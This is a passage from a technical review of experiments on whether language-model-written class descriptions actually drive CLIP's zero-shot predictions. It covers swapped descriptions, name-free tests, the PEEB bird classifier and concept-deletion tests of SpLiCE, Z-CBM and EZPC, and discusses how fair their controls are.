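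Swapping descriptions affected accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63% on satellite images, from 40.47% to 35.52% on places and from 43.99% to 38.42% on textures. It barely changed on pets (86.54% to 86.28%) or birds (52.47% to 52.52%). Roth and colleagues point out that descriptions often contain keywords of their class, so a swapped list brings in the keywords of a different one. But every bird list describes beaks, wings and plumage, so the general subject stays the same after a swap. CLIP seems to respond to that general subject and hardly at all to the details that distinguish species, which a birdwatcher would want in an explanation. The developers of PEEB, a bird classifier covered in the next section, also swapped bird descriptions.

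A stricter test by Xue and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They paired class names with both matching and mismatched descriptions, and counted CLIP as correct only if it chose the right name and a description belonging to it. CLIP did so for 2.28% of pictures, but it chose the right name for 78.24% when given only names. The test is harsh because a description written for one class may be true of several.

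Ma and colleagues removed the ensembling another way, by including the class name in only one text per class and leaving it out of the descriptions. GPT-3's lists then reached 61.99% on ImageNet, randomly assigned lists reached 61.88%, and the name alone reached 61.87%. On birds, the random lists were slightly ahead, 52.00% to 51.79%. GPT-3's lists led by 1.9 points on satellite images and 0.9 on places.

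Ma and colleagues gave the text containing the class name its own weight and reported results with the weight that worked best for each set of lists. A large enough weight makes the descriptions irrelevant, so random lists could not fall far below plain CLIP. They chose the best weight for GPT-3's lists too, yet those lists gave almost no benefit on most of the seven datasets.

### Equal accuracy with different predictions

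Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still label many pictures differently. Suppose CLIP labels 57 of 100 pictures correctly from class names. Another method would label 58 correctly if it fixed six of CLIP's errors and introduced five new ones, or if it fixed two and introduced one.

Roth and colleagues found that GPT-3's descriptions changed more labels than random strings did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This was true even on food and satellite images, where the random strings were more accurate overall. A description may well have decided the label for some of those images, and we cannot rule that out from an average over a dataset. The counts do not show which phrase changed a label or whether its meaning mattered. Using a different random list for each class would probably change many labels too.

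If descriptions and noise help in different ways, combining them should help more than either alone. Roth and colleagues tested this and also added a broad category word, which they got by asking GPT-3 what a dataset's classes have in common. In the pets dataset, the text for a boxer begins "A photo of a breed: a boxer", which rules out the athlete. Five of the eight datasets had a usable category word. On ViT-B/32, adding it to plain CLIP raised the average from 57.34% to 58.96%, which was higher than with GPT-3's descriptions. Random strings with the category word gave 59.47%, and adding GPT-3's descriptions to both gave 60.21%.

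The last step is the evidence for the descriptions, but nearly all of its net gain across the five datasets with a category word came from satellite images, where the score rose from 48.51% to 51.64%. On three other datasets, covering flowers, aircraft and cars, adding the descriptions lowered the average slightly, from 51.78% to 51.67%.

The choice of category word matters more. Calling dog and cat breeds a "place" instead of a "breed" cut accuracy on pets from 86.73% to 79.91%, and calling dishes a "breed" instead of a "food" cut accuracy on food from 84.66% to 79.41%. Birds were again an exception, with "land use" working slightly better than "bird".

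The mixture of meaning and noise also appears in VLMs other than CLIP. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write texts that a VLM scores as similar to pictures of a class. They tested seven VLMs on six datasets, and the texts beat the 80 templates in 33 of the 42 combinations. In ten of those 33, fewer than a quarter of the texts contained any information about the class. Many were phrases like "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name.

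For the other 23 combinations, they tested the informative and uninformative texts separately. The informative texts beat the templates in 19 cases, and the uninformative ones gave a considerable gain in 16. With CLIP on flowers, the templates reached 63.31%, the uninformative texts 72.19% and the informative ones 73.77%. On birds, the uninformative texts did worse than the templates, with 46.50% against 51.48%, and the informative ones reached 52.88%. The informative texts include non-visual facts, such as that a bird lives in North America.

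### Comparing image neighbourhoods

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that would separate meaningful descriptions from random ones when accuracy does not. They first removed the class names and pooled the descriptions of all classes into one list. They then used CLIP to score each picture against every description, which gave each picture a row of scores. If the descriptions pick out real visual properties, pictures that look alike should have similar rows.

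To check this, Lin and colleagues compare the rows with the vectors from DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. For each picture they find its $k$ nearest neighbours according to the rows and its $k$ nearest neighbours according to DINOv2. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all pictures:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{|N_{\text{descriptions}} \cap N_{\text{DINOv2}}|}{k}$$

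The value of $k$ is the average number of pictures per class. If $k$ is 10 and four pictures appear in both sets, the score for that picture is 0.4.

The ranking was the same on two bird datasets and CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Randomly chosen descriptions shared by all classes scored lowest, followed by WaffleCLIP's strings and then Menon and Vondrick's descriptions. Descriptions from ESCHER, which revises its texts over many rounds, scored as high as Menon and Vondrick's or higher, and plain class names scored highest. Classification was about as accurate with the random sets as with the meaningful ones, so the measure shows a difference that accuracy does not.

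The size of the sets may explain some of the gap, because a pool with a separate list for each class gives more measurements per picture than one short list shared by all classes. Lin and colleagues warn that the score becomes harder to interpret for large sets and is sensitive to uneven class sizes.

A higher score means that CLIP's responses to the descriptions contain information about how pictures look. The classifier may not use that information, though, because its prompts include the class names that the measure removes. When Lin and colleagues left the names in, the consistent ranking disappeared.

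## Experiments that remove the class name

Most of the experiments above kept the class name in the prompt. A *name-free test* removes it, so "hen, which has a red comb" becomes "a red comb" or "a bird with a red comb", and the classifier can use only the descriptions.

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, combined this test with a swap test on the CUB photographs of 200 bird species. They gave Menon and Vondrick's classifier either the right descriptions or descriptions from other species, with and without the species names.

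| Accuracy on CUB (%) | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Right descriptions | 53.78 | 5.89 |
| Descriptions from other species | 52.88 | 0.59 |

CLIP scored 52.02% from the names alone, and guessing would score 0.5%. Removing the names lowered accuracy by 48 points. Wrong descriptions lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points when the names were included, but reduced it to the level of guessing when the names were removed. The right descriptions therefore contain some information about the species, but without the names they identify only about one bird in 17.

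Pham and colleagues also replaced the common names with scientific ones, so that "Painted Bunting" became "Passerina ciris". A scientific name identifies the species just as precisely but is rarer on the internet, where CLIP's training captions came from. CLIP's accuracy fell to 5.95% with scientific names alone and to 7.66% with descriptions added. Descriptions thus added 1.7 points with scientific names, about the same as the 1.8 points they added with common names, although one would expect them to help most when CLIP does not recognise the name. On NABirds, a dataset of 555 species, they similarly added 1.5 points with scientific names and 1.7 with common ones.

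Gare and colleagues tested a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 55.31% with class names alone, 59.47% with GPT-3's descriptions added after the names, and 15.50% with the descriptions alone. Removing the names also sharply reduced accuracy on four other versions of ImageNet, including one of sketches. They conclude that the descriptions "supply little visual evidence" and that the accuracy comes from the name.

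### Unfamiliar text and relative descriptions

CLIP learned from captions, and few captions consist only of a phrase like "long tail". So some of the drop could come from the unusual format rather than the missing name.

Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, avoided bare fragments by putting a broad category word where the name had been. A text about the rhinoceros auklet, a seabird, then describes "a bird". They compared short phrases in Menon and Vondrick's style, each about one body part or attribute, with full sentences that describe the object more freely. These are their results for CLIP ViT-B/32:

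| Accuracy (%) | Name only | Sentences without names | Phrases without names | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 classes) | 51.5 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Dog breeds (120) | 54.0 | 16.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cars (196) | 54.2 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Flowers (102) | 58.8 | 21.4 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Cat and dog breeds (37) | 81.6 | 42.9 | 16.0 | 2.7 |
| Dishes (101) | 62.1 | 55.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |

Accuracy on birds was four times as high with sentences as with phrases, so a very low score for phrases partly reflects how they are written. The sentences may also contain more information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. Even with sentences, accuracy was 36 points lower than with class names.

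Dishes are the exception, since sentences without class names scored within seven points of the class names. This is probably because descriptions of dishes list ingredients, and CLIP has learned the names of ingredients. Descriptions of other classes can also name objects. For example, GPT-3's list for "school bus" includes "stop sign". Removing the class name leaves these other names in place, so a good score doesn't always mean that CLIP can recognise shapes, colours and parts from words.

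Baron and colleagues then trained CLIP further on name-free descriptions of 4,700 classes from a larger version of ImageNet. With ViT-L/14, accuracy with phrases rose from 3.6% to 16.5% on birds and from 5.6% to 30.0% on flowers, and accuracy with sentences rose from 19.8% to 24.0% on birds. The extra training left out every test class, so some of CLIP's earlier failure must have come from inexperience with name-free descriptions. But the same model reached 62.6% on birds from names alone, so most of the gap between names and descriptions remained.

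Replacing the class name with a more general term has not worked well either. In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition*, Buettner and Kovashka (2023) replaced the names with "an object" and concluded that describing classes only by their attributes is ineffective. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) reports that CLIP also loses a lot of accuracy when "bird" or "flower" replaces the name in encyclopedia text.

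A second objection is that the meaning of some descriptions, such as "long tail", depends on the class, which is why Menon and Vondrick put the name in each prompt. Removing the name changes what the remaining words mean. A category word such as "bird" restores some of the context, but a tail that is long for a wren may be short for a pheasant. A name-free test may therefore underestimate what a description contributes to the full prompt.

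Swapping descriptions while keeping the names avoids this problem, because every description still has a name to refer to. For birds, the descriptions also contributed very little in that test, only 0.9 points. The objection is stronger for satellite images, where Roth and colleagues found that swapping caused a drop of almost ten points.

### Better than guessing

Gare and colleagues measured 15.50% accuracy on ImageNet, which is 155 times the 0.1% expected from guessing among its 1,000 classes. GPT-3's descriptions clearly help CLIP distinguish classes, and "little visual evidence" understates this. The descriptions were also never meant to be used without the class name, and many of them fit several classes. For example, "cash register" is listed for both a shoe store and a barber shop.

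However, information in the descriptions may not affect predictions when the name is present. Suppose CLIP labels 55 of 100 pictures correctly from names alone and 15 correctly from descriptions alone. If all 15 are among the 55, the descriptions are informative but may add nothing to the names, whereas if some are among the other 45, the descriptions could correct mistakes. The score without names is 15% in both cases. On ImageNet, adding descriptions to the names raised accuracy by 4.2 points, but WaffleCLIP's random strings also raise accuracy, so this gain may not come from the information in the descriptions.

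An effect should be easier to find in categories whose names CLIP has never learned. Menon and Vondrick tried the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and Wordle, an online word game that became popular in January 2022. They date CLIP's training to February 2021. They added a few pictures of each to the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, ranked the pictures by how well they matched each category, and counted how many of the new ones appeared in the top ten. With GPT-3's descriptions, all of them did. With the names alone, CLIP found no pictures of Wordle and returned keyboards instead. It found 10% of the Ever Given pictures. The one ship it found had its name written on the hull, and CLIP can read text in pictures.

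This shows that CLIP can recognise things from descriptions when the class name doesn't help. But the sample is tiny. Menon and Vondrick write that they added five pictures per category, although a recall of 10% and their mention of nine missed ships imply that they added ten of the Ever Given. The task is also easier than identifying birds, because few ImageNet pictures look like a grid of coloured letter tiles, whereas a sparrow in CUB looks much like many other sparrows.

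### Choosing descriptions with labelled pictures

Gare and colleagues attribute the low scores obtained without class names to the way GPT-3 writes descriptions. It is given only the class name, not the images, so it describes strawberries as red even when the dataset consists of uncoloured sketches. They propose using images to choose the descriptions for each class.

Their method starts with a large pool of phrases and uses CLIP to score how well each one matches each labelled training picture. It then trains a linear classifier on these scores, and for each class it keeps the five phrases that the classifier weights most heavily. It doesn't use the linear classifier on new pictures, but assigns each one to the class whose five phrases match it best on average.

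They applied this method to GPT-3's phrases and to a larger pool from two attribute datasets, VAW and LSA. They also tried removing the limit of five phrases and counting each phrase in proportion to its weight for the class.

| ImageNet accuracy without names (%) | Five phrases per class | No limit, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases chosen from GPT-3's pool | 19.40 | 18.06 |
| Phrases chosen from VAW and LSA | 23.80 | 45.53 |

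GPT-3's original lists scored 15.50%, so choosing again from the same phrases raised the score by 3.9 points. Gare and colleagues conclude that "the selection mechanism, not the vocabulary, is what makes attributes informative."

Their results contradict the second half of that claim. With the same selection method, the larger pool added 4.4 points when each class had five phrases and 27.5 when there was no limit. Without the limit, reselecting phrases from GPT-3's pool scored lower than GPT-3's original lists on sketches (7.08% against 9.60%) and on a set of especially difficult photographs (6.68% against 8.57%).

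Selection does matter, however, because the phrases in VAW and LSA are not assigned to ImageNet classes, and someone or something has to choose which ones to use for each class. When all the chosen phrases were weighted equally, the larger pool still reached 45.25%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from which phrases each class received rather than from their weights. A rich vocabulary and labelled pictures seem to be useful mainly in combination.

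The 45.53% result is also not zero-shot, because the method needed 16 labelled pictures of every class. With one picture per class, the method scored 23.17% and an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors scored about the same (24.46%). With 16 pictures per class, the ordinary classifier scored much higher than the method, at 57.10%.

A control experiment by Gare and colleagues gives another reason for caution about the words. They trained a linear classifier on all of ImageNet, using only each picture's similarity to 1,024 text strings. Its accuracy was 71.05% when the strings were real attributes and 65.37% when they were random. Meaning added 5.7 points, but a classifier with enough labelled data could get most of its accuracy from meaningless strings.

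Vocabulary also limited the method on iNaturalist, a dataset whose classes have scientific names. CLIP scored 3% using the names. Phrases chosen with a few pictures per class raised the score to 7.25%, but they came from VAW's list of about 600 attributes, many of which suit people better than species.

### Keeping one prompt with the name

In the test that Ma and colleagues used to remove ensembling, only one text per class contains the name, such as "An image of apple pie." The others are bare descriptions like "crispy brown crust". A weight $w$ controls how much the named text counts. When every class has the same number $m$ of descriptions, the score is, up to a constant factor,

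$$s(c,x) = w\,\phi(d_{\text{name}},x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(d_i,x)$$

The class name counts ten times as much as all the descriptions together when $w = 10$, and not at all when $w = 0$.

They used this score to test their method for choosing descriptions. The method uses CLIP to shortlist three classes from their names, then uses labelled pictures to choose five descriptions for each. The results below use CLIP ViT-B/32 and the best value of $w$ in each case.

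| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite images | Places | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 61.87 | 51.69 | 40.92 | 39.01 | 43.09 | 62.81 |
| GPT-3's own lists | 61.99 | 51.79 | 43.31 | 39.91 | 43.09 | 62.97 |
| Chosen from GPT-3's descriptions | 62.57 | 53.80 | 49.89 | 42.64 | 47.23 | 66.37 |
| Chosen from a "random" pool | 62.18 | 52.31 | 40.82 | 40.44 | 44.73 | 66.12 |

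The chosen descriptions gave higher accuracy than GPT-3's own lists on every dataset, though only slightly higher on ImageNet. Because the name appears just once, ensembling over wordings of the name cannot explain the gain. The method also raised accuracy on birds from 37.54% to 40.32% with ALIGN, another VLM.

The last row helps separate the effect of the words from the effect of the labelled pictures. On flowers, the random pool gave 3.3 of the 3.6 points gained, so almost any pool seems to work there once labelled pictures guide the choice. On satellite images, the random pool gave no gain, while GPT-3's descriptions gave nine points. The meaning of the descriptions therefore seems to matter a great deal for satellite images and very little for flowers. The satellite result needs some caution because that dataset has no separate training set, so some of the 1,000 pictures per class used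 to choose descriptions may also have been test pictures. The method used 732 labelled pictures per class for ImageNet and 29 for birds.

Ma and colleagues also set $w$ to zero, using descriptions from Llama 3, an open language model they had asked to explain the differences between classes that are easily confused. Llama's own lists scored 11.65% on ImageNet and 3.47% on birds, while the chosen descriptions scored 50.10% and 41.53%. This looks like strong evidence that well-chosen descriptions can replace class names.

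But the names still affect the result at $w = 0$, because CLIP uses them to shortlist three classes. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) reports that CLIP's first choice on ImageNet was right for 64.2% of pictures, and that the right class was among its top five for 89.4%. The share for the top three must lie between those numbers, so even a random pick from the shortlist would be right for 21% to 30% of pictures.

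The baselines apparently did not have this advantage, since randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.08% on ImageNet, about what guessing among all 1,000 classes would give. The jump from 11.65% to 50.10% therefore combines the effect of better descriptions with that of the shortlist. A fairer comparison is with CLIP's first choice from the class names, which scored 61.87% on ImageNet and 51.69% on birds. On both datasets, this first choice was more accurate than the choice based on the chosen descriptions. The two were equal on textures, at 43.09%, and the chosen descriptions did better on satellite images.

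### PEEB, a classifier without names

Pham and colleagues built a bird classifier, PEEB, that never receives the species name. It compares descriptions with parts of the bird rather than the whole picture. PEEB builds on OWL-ViT, a program that finds objects in a picture that match a text prompt.

GPT-4 first writes a short phrase about each of 12 body parts for every species. For the cardinal's beak, it wrote "stout, conical, and orange". When PEEB receives a picture, its image encoder produces a vector for each small patch. For each of the 12 part names, such as "beak", PEEB picks the patch vector that best matches the name. A small neural network converts the 12 chosen vectors into a form that PEEB can compare with text. The score of species $c$ is then

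$$s(c,x) = \sum_{p=1}^{12} u_p(x)\cdot t_{c,p}$$

where $u_p(x)$ is the converted vector for part $p$ of the bird in the picture, and $t_{c,p}$ is the text vector of the phrase about that part. In Menon and Vondrick's formula, all the descriptions meet the same image vector, so only their average matters. In PEEB, each phrase meets a different vector. Exchanging the phrases for the beak and the tail would leave their average unchanged but would change the score.

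PEEB identified 64.33% of the CUB birds, compared with 53.78% for Menon and Vondrick's method with class names. PEEB's accuracy fell to 0.88% with phrases from other species, which shows that its predictions depend on the descriptions. A user can therefore add a species by writing 12 phrases. On NABirds, PEEB scored 69.03%, compared with 41.01% for Menon and Vondrick's method with common names.

Pham and colleagues trained PEEB on 234,693 bird pictures covering 10,740 species, so this is not a comparison between two ways of using CLIP. PEEB first learned to match parts of birds with GPT-4's phrases, then learned to locate the parts by imitating a larger version of OWL-ViT. An untrained version scored 0.55% on CUB, about the same as guessing.

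PEEB's training data excluded CUB's test pictures but included other pictures of the same species. When Pham and colleagues left out all 200 CUB species, accuracy fell to 17.90%. That is still more than twice the 7.66% that Menon and Vondrick's method reached with scientific names, so PEEB learned something about descriptions that carries over to new species. On NABirds, the results were much closer, at 7.47% for PEEB and 6.27% for Menon and Vondrick's method.

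Most of PEEB's accuracy on CUB therefore depends on training with pictures of each species paired with that species' phrases. The training uses no species names, but a set of 12 phrases that always accompanies pictures of one species can serve as a name. PEEB could learn to link the phrases to the bird without learning what the phrases mean.

Some other results fit this explanation. Given the phrase for only one body part, PEEB identified 45.44% of the birds when that part was the one most often visible, and 37.02% when it was the one least often visible. Few people could tell 200 species apart from one phrase about one part. The vector for each part also contains information from the rest of the picture, so a match labelled "beak" need not depend only on the beak. PEEB also mislocated some parts. Even in pictures it classified correctly, the box it drew for the nape missed the point human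 annotators had marked 69% of the time, compared with 3% for the beak.

Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's phrases for 20 bird species by hand and found factual errors in 45% of them. GPT-4 described the blue bunting's belly as "soft, creamy white", although it is blue. It used the same phrase for a quail with a cinnamon belly and a flycatcher with a yellow one. Training on images paired with these phrases taught PEEB to connect "creamy white" with blue, cinnamon and yellow, which a reader would not expect.

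As a result, replacing the wrong phrases with correct ones did not improve accuracy. Pham and colleagues had to search for corrected phrases that PEEB responded to properly, and they found them for 17 species. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points on those species and by 0.8 points over all 200. For the other species, PEEB's chart can correctly show that the phrase "creamy white" raised a bird's score, but a reader may still be wrong to infer that PEEB detected a white belly.

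## Experiments that delete concepts or edit descriptions

Swapping whole description lists or removing class names shows how much the text matters on average. To test whether "red comb" changed the classifier's prediction for one photograph of a hen, a user can delete that concept and run the classifier again.

A *deletion test* does this for many pictures. It ranks the concepts behind each prediction by importance, removes the top few, and records how far the class score drops and how often the predicted class changes. *FaCT* (2025) explains that a more accurate ranking should produce a sharper drop. In Menon and Vondrick's classifier, readers can calculate the effect of a deletion from the bars, as with "cheese" in the burrito chart. Recent deletion tests mostly evaluate methods that explain CLIP with one long list of concepts shared by all classes.

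### Three methods that use a shared concept list

SpLiCE, the method in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuilds CLIP's image vector from the vectors of a few words. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions. Let $v$ be the image vector and $p_1$ to $p_m$ the text vectors of these phrases, after a shift that centres images and texts on the same point. SpLiCE finds weights $w_j \geq 0$ that minimise

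$$\Big\lVert v - \sum_j w_j p_j \Big\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

The first term penalises differences between the rebuilt vector and the original image vector. The second pushes most weights to exactly zero, which leaves about 5 to 20 concepts per picture. The program then compares the rebuilt vector with the class names, as CLIP does with the original. For example, SpLiCE describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

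Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the same idea to about five million noun phrases. Their method, Z-CBM, first retrieves the 2,048 phrases most similar to the picture. It then runs nearly the same regression on those phrases, but allows negative weights. The predicted class is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\Big(\sum_j w_j p_j,\; t_c\Big)$$

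where $t_c$ is the text vector of the class name. Concept $j$ therefore contributes $w_j\,(p_j \cdot t_c)$ to the score of class $c$, apart from a rescaling that is the same for every class.

The third method, EZPC, comes from Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. It avoids solving a new regression for each picture by learning one direction $a_j$ per concept in advance. The class score is

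$$s(c,x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (v\cdot a_j)(t_c\cdot a_j)$$

A concept contributes a lot when the vectors for the picture and the class name both point strongly in its direction. Each $a_j$ starts as the text vector of a phrase that GPT-3 wrote, such as "has feathers", and training then moves it. Training minimizes $L_{\text{match}} + \lambda L_{\text{recon}}$, where $L_{\text{match}}$ measures how far the directions have moved from their phrases and $L_{\text{recon}}$ measures how much EZPC's class probabilities differ from CLIP's. CLIP stays fixed, and training needs no image labels. EZPC uses 4,751 concepts for ImageNet and shows the user the ten with the largest contributions.

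All three methods still use only the class name as the text for a class. Nobody has to write that a hen has a red comb, because CLIP's text encoder already links "red comb" to "hen". Using only the name avoids false descriptions of a class, but it can bring in associations unrelated to the picture. For photographs of the sea, EZPC's top concepts include "a hammock", although no hammock is visible.

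The methods differ in how well they preserve CLIP's decisions. Ozdemir and colleagues compared them on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. On images from the 20 classes excluded from EZPC's training, CLIP was right 70.7% of the time, EZPC 69.0%, Z-CBM 57.9% and SpLiCE 40.9%. Yamaguchi and colleagues got a better result for Z-CBM with ViT-B/32 on the full ImageNet, where Z-CBM's accuracy was 62.70% and CLIP's was 61.88%.

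### Deleting one named concept

In a SpLiCE experiment on photographs of celebrities, deleting concepts had the effect their names would predict. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender went from 97% to 96%.

This is a good design because it could have failed. If the weight on "glasses" had stood for something else, such as age, there would be no reason for deleting it to hurt performance only on the glasses task. But the deleted concept was almost the same as the class, as "hen" would be in a hen detector. A harder test would delete "red comb" and check whether the classifier gets worse at recognizing hens.

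*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory of such experiments, points out that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how. Even a clean drop in accuracy on hens after ablating the comb would not show whether the model had used the comb as evidence for hens or against turkeys.

Rebuilding the image vector may also change the label before anyone deletes a concept. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) notes that decompositions like SpLiCE's lose a substantial part of the information in the original vector. SpLiCE's developers found that their vocabulary often rebuilt the vector no more closely than random directions did, although it preserved accuracy much better. They attribute the poor match to non-semantic "noise" in CLIP's vectors. In its own SpLiCE experiment, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026)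 discards every picture whose label changes from the rebuilding alone.

### Deleting EZPC's top ten concepts

Ozdemir and colleagues ran a larger deletion test on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet-100. For each picture they removed the concepts with the largest contributions to the class score, and as a control they removed ten concepts at random.

| Concepts deleted | Average drop in class score | Predictions changed |
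|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | near zero | 1.4% |

They conclude that the concepts correspond to directions that CLIP uses causally when it decides. The table supports much less than that.

The result in the middle column was almost certain in advance because EZPC's class score is a sum. Deleting ten terms lowers the score by exactly their total. The drop grows with each deletion as long as the deleted terms are positive, and the top-ranked terms are positive because the ranking puts the largest first. Ozdemir and colleagues call EZPC's explanations faithful "by construction", as Menon and Vondrick did with theirs. For EZPC's own score, this is true in the sense that the terms add up to the score, and measuring the drop only confirms that they do.

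The changed predictions are more informative because they also depend on the other classes. But the published formula is unclear about what happens to those classes. They might lose the same ten concepts as the predicted class, their own top ten, or none. If only the predicted class loses concepts, deleting "feathers" could change the prediction from hen to albatross even though feathers support both classes equally.

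Removing all ten of the concepts that EZPC would have shown the user changed its prediction in 16.9% of cases and left it unchanged in the other 83.1%. Redundancy may explain some of this, since the list contains near-duplicates such as "brightly colored feathers" and "red, blue, and yellow feathers". The rest is probably due to the number of concepts involved. Ozdemir and colleagues found an average of 490 active concepts per picture, with a median of 190, counting a concept as active when it contributes more than 0.01 to the score. Together, 490 active concepts contribute at least 4.9, which is more than twenty times the 0.226 lost with the top ten. Even for the median picture, the active concepts contribute at least 1.9.

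Ozdemir and colleagues argue that the explanations do not need to be sparse, because ranking the concepts is enough. Ranking identifies the largest terms, but those terms can make up a small part of the score. A useful further test would be to delete all but the top ten concepts and count how often the prediction stays the same.

### A fairer random control

Deleting ten random concepts is a weak control. With 490 of the 4,751 concepts active, ten random concepts include about one active concept on average, and fewer than one for the median picture. The experiment therefore compares deleting ten large terms with deleting about one modest term and nine that hardly matter. Any sum of thousands of unequal numbers would show a similar gap, regardless of what the numbers represented.

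A better control draws its random concepts only from those already in use. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) does this for a model that predicts whether a patient will die. The method selects 64 concepts, and the control deletes from the same 64 in random order. The gap between ranked and random deletion was widest at 26 deletions, where removing the top-ranked concepts shifted the predicted probability by 0.170 and removing random ones shifted it by 0.099. This ratio of 1.7 is much smaller than EZPC's twelvefold difference in changed predictions, but the two ratios are not directly comparable, partly because two sets of 26 drawn from 64 concepts share many members.

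A stricter control matches the total size of what is removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of language models' written reasoning, adds random features to the control set until their combined effect on the model's internal vector is as large as that of the features being tested. For EZPC, this could mean deleting lower-ranked concepts until they also account for 0.226 of the class score. If deleting the top ten still changed many more predictions, that would show that the effect depends on which concepts are deleted as well as on how much of the score they account for.

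A concept can also look more or less important depending on the value that replaces its score. EZPC's test sets a concept's contribution to zero, but zero has no special meaning in CLIP's space, and real pictures may rarely have that value. Researchers can instead replace the score with its average over many pictures, which removes only what is unusual about this picture. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two options in image classifiers and found that setting directions to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

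Deletion tests with suitable comparisons can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a method that ties the concepts of an ordinary image classifier to language. When the method learned its concepts without that tie, accuracy stayed the same but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. This is evidence that the two versions found different concepts. However, *FaCT* warns against comparing deletion scores across different concept sets, because importance may be concentrated in a few concepts in one set and spread over many in the other.

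### What the deletion test leaves out

EZPC's deletion test provides no evidence that the direction called "red crest" has anything to do with red crests, because the test uses only the directions, not their names. If someone shuffled the 4,751 names so that this direction was called "wooden body", every number in the test would stay the same, including the 845 changed predictions.

Agreement with CLIP does not settle this either. If the directions $a_j$ are the columns of a matrix $A$, EZPC's class score is

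$$s(c,x) = v\,A A^{\top} t_c^{\top}$$

with $v$ and $t_c$ written as rows. Replacing $A$ with $AR$, where $R$ is any rotation of the concept axes, changes the individual contributions but not the score, since $RR^{\top}$ cancels. This is the same freedom that let versions A and B of a class share every prediction while showing different bars. Only the matching part of the training objective ties a direction to its name.

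The learned directions seem only loosely tied to their phrases. After training, the average cosine between a direction and the text vector of its own phrase was 0.651, with a range from 0.559 to 0.822. Ozdemir and colleagues take this to mean that the concepts kept their meaning. But the text vectors of two different phrases in the same model are even more similar, with an average cosine of 0.692, because CLIP's text vectors all point in broadly similar directions.

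The names may still be right, since training may have moved the directions away from all the phrases at once. The missing comparison is between each learned direction and the other phrases. If the direction for "red crest" has a cosine of 0.65 with "red crest" and about 0.45 with everything else, the name fits well, but if it also has a cosine of 0.64 with "a pack of dholes", the name is close to arbitrary. Counting how many of the 4,751 directions are closest to their own phrase would be a simple way to report this.

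EZPC worked only when its directions moved away from the original text vectors. With those vectors unchanged, its accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 1.3% for the classes used in training and 0% for the others. Training only to imitate CLIP raised these to 68.0% and 70.8%, and training both to imitate CLIP and to match the names gave 67.4% and 69.0%. When Ozdemir and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 100, which favours imitation over matching the names, accuracy stayed high but unrelated concepts appeared among the top ten, so high accuracy does little to ensure that the names stay meaningful.

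Another problem with the conclusion about what CLIP uses is that the test deletes concepts from EZPC rather than CLIP. EZPC and CLIP chose the same class for 92.9% of pictures on ImageNet-100 but only 72.4% on the full ImageNet, so for more than a quarter of ImageNet pictures, EZPC explains a prediction that CLIP did not make. Even when the two models agree, the rotation argument shows that they can reach the same prediction using different concepts.

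### Deleting and inserting concepts in Z-CBM

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested Z-CBM on photographs of birds, deleting concepts in order of weight. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest-weighted concepts and slowly but steadily when they started with the lowest-weighted ones. They infer that Z-CBM relies on the concepts it ranks highly and that all the selected concepts are essential.

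This result again follows partly from the method. The weights are chosen to reconstruct the image vector, so removing the largest ones generally degrades the reconstruction fastest. But accuracy is a separate outcome from reconstruction quality, which makes this a stronger test than EZPC's score drop. They also deleted concepts in random order, and this control avoids the flaw in EZPC's because it drew only from concepts already selected for the picture.

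A concept with a large weight helps describe the picture, but it may not help choose the class. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, Z-CBM's top five concepts include "modern sofa", with a weight of 0.269. The sofa may well be in the photograph, but it is a poor reason for preferring one breed to another. A concept's contribution to a class also depends on $p_j \cdot t_c$, the similarity between the concept and the class name, which a ranking by weight ignores.

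In a second experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues added human-annotated bird attributes, then reran the regression without the penalty on large weights. Accuracy rose as they added more. They conclude that people can correct Z-CBM by changing its concepts.

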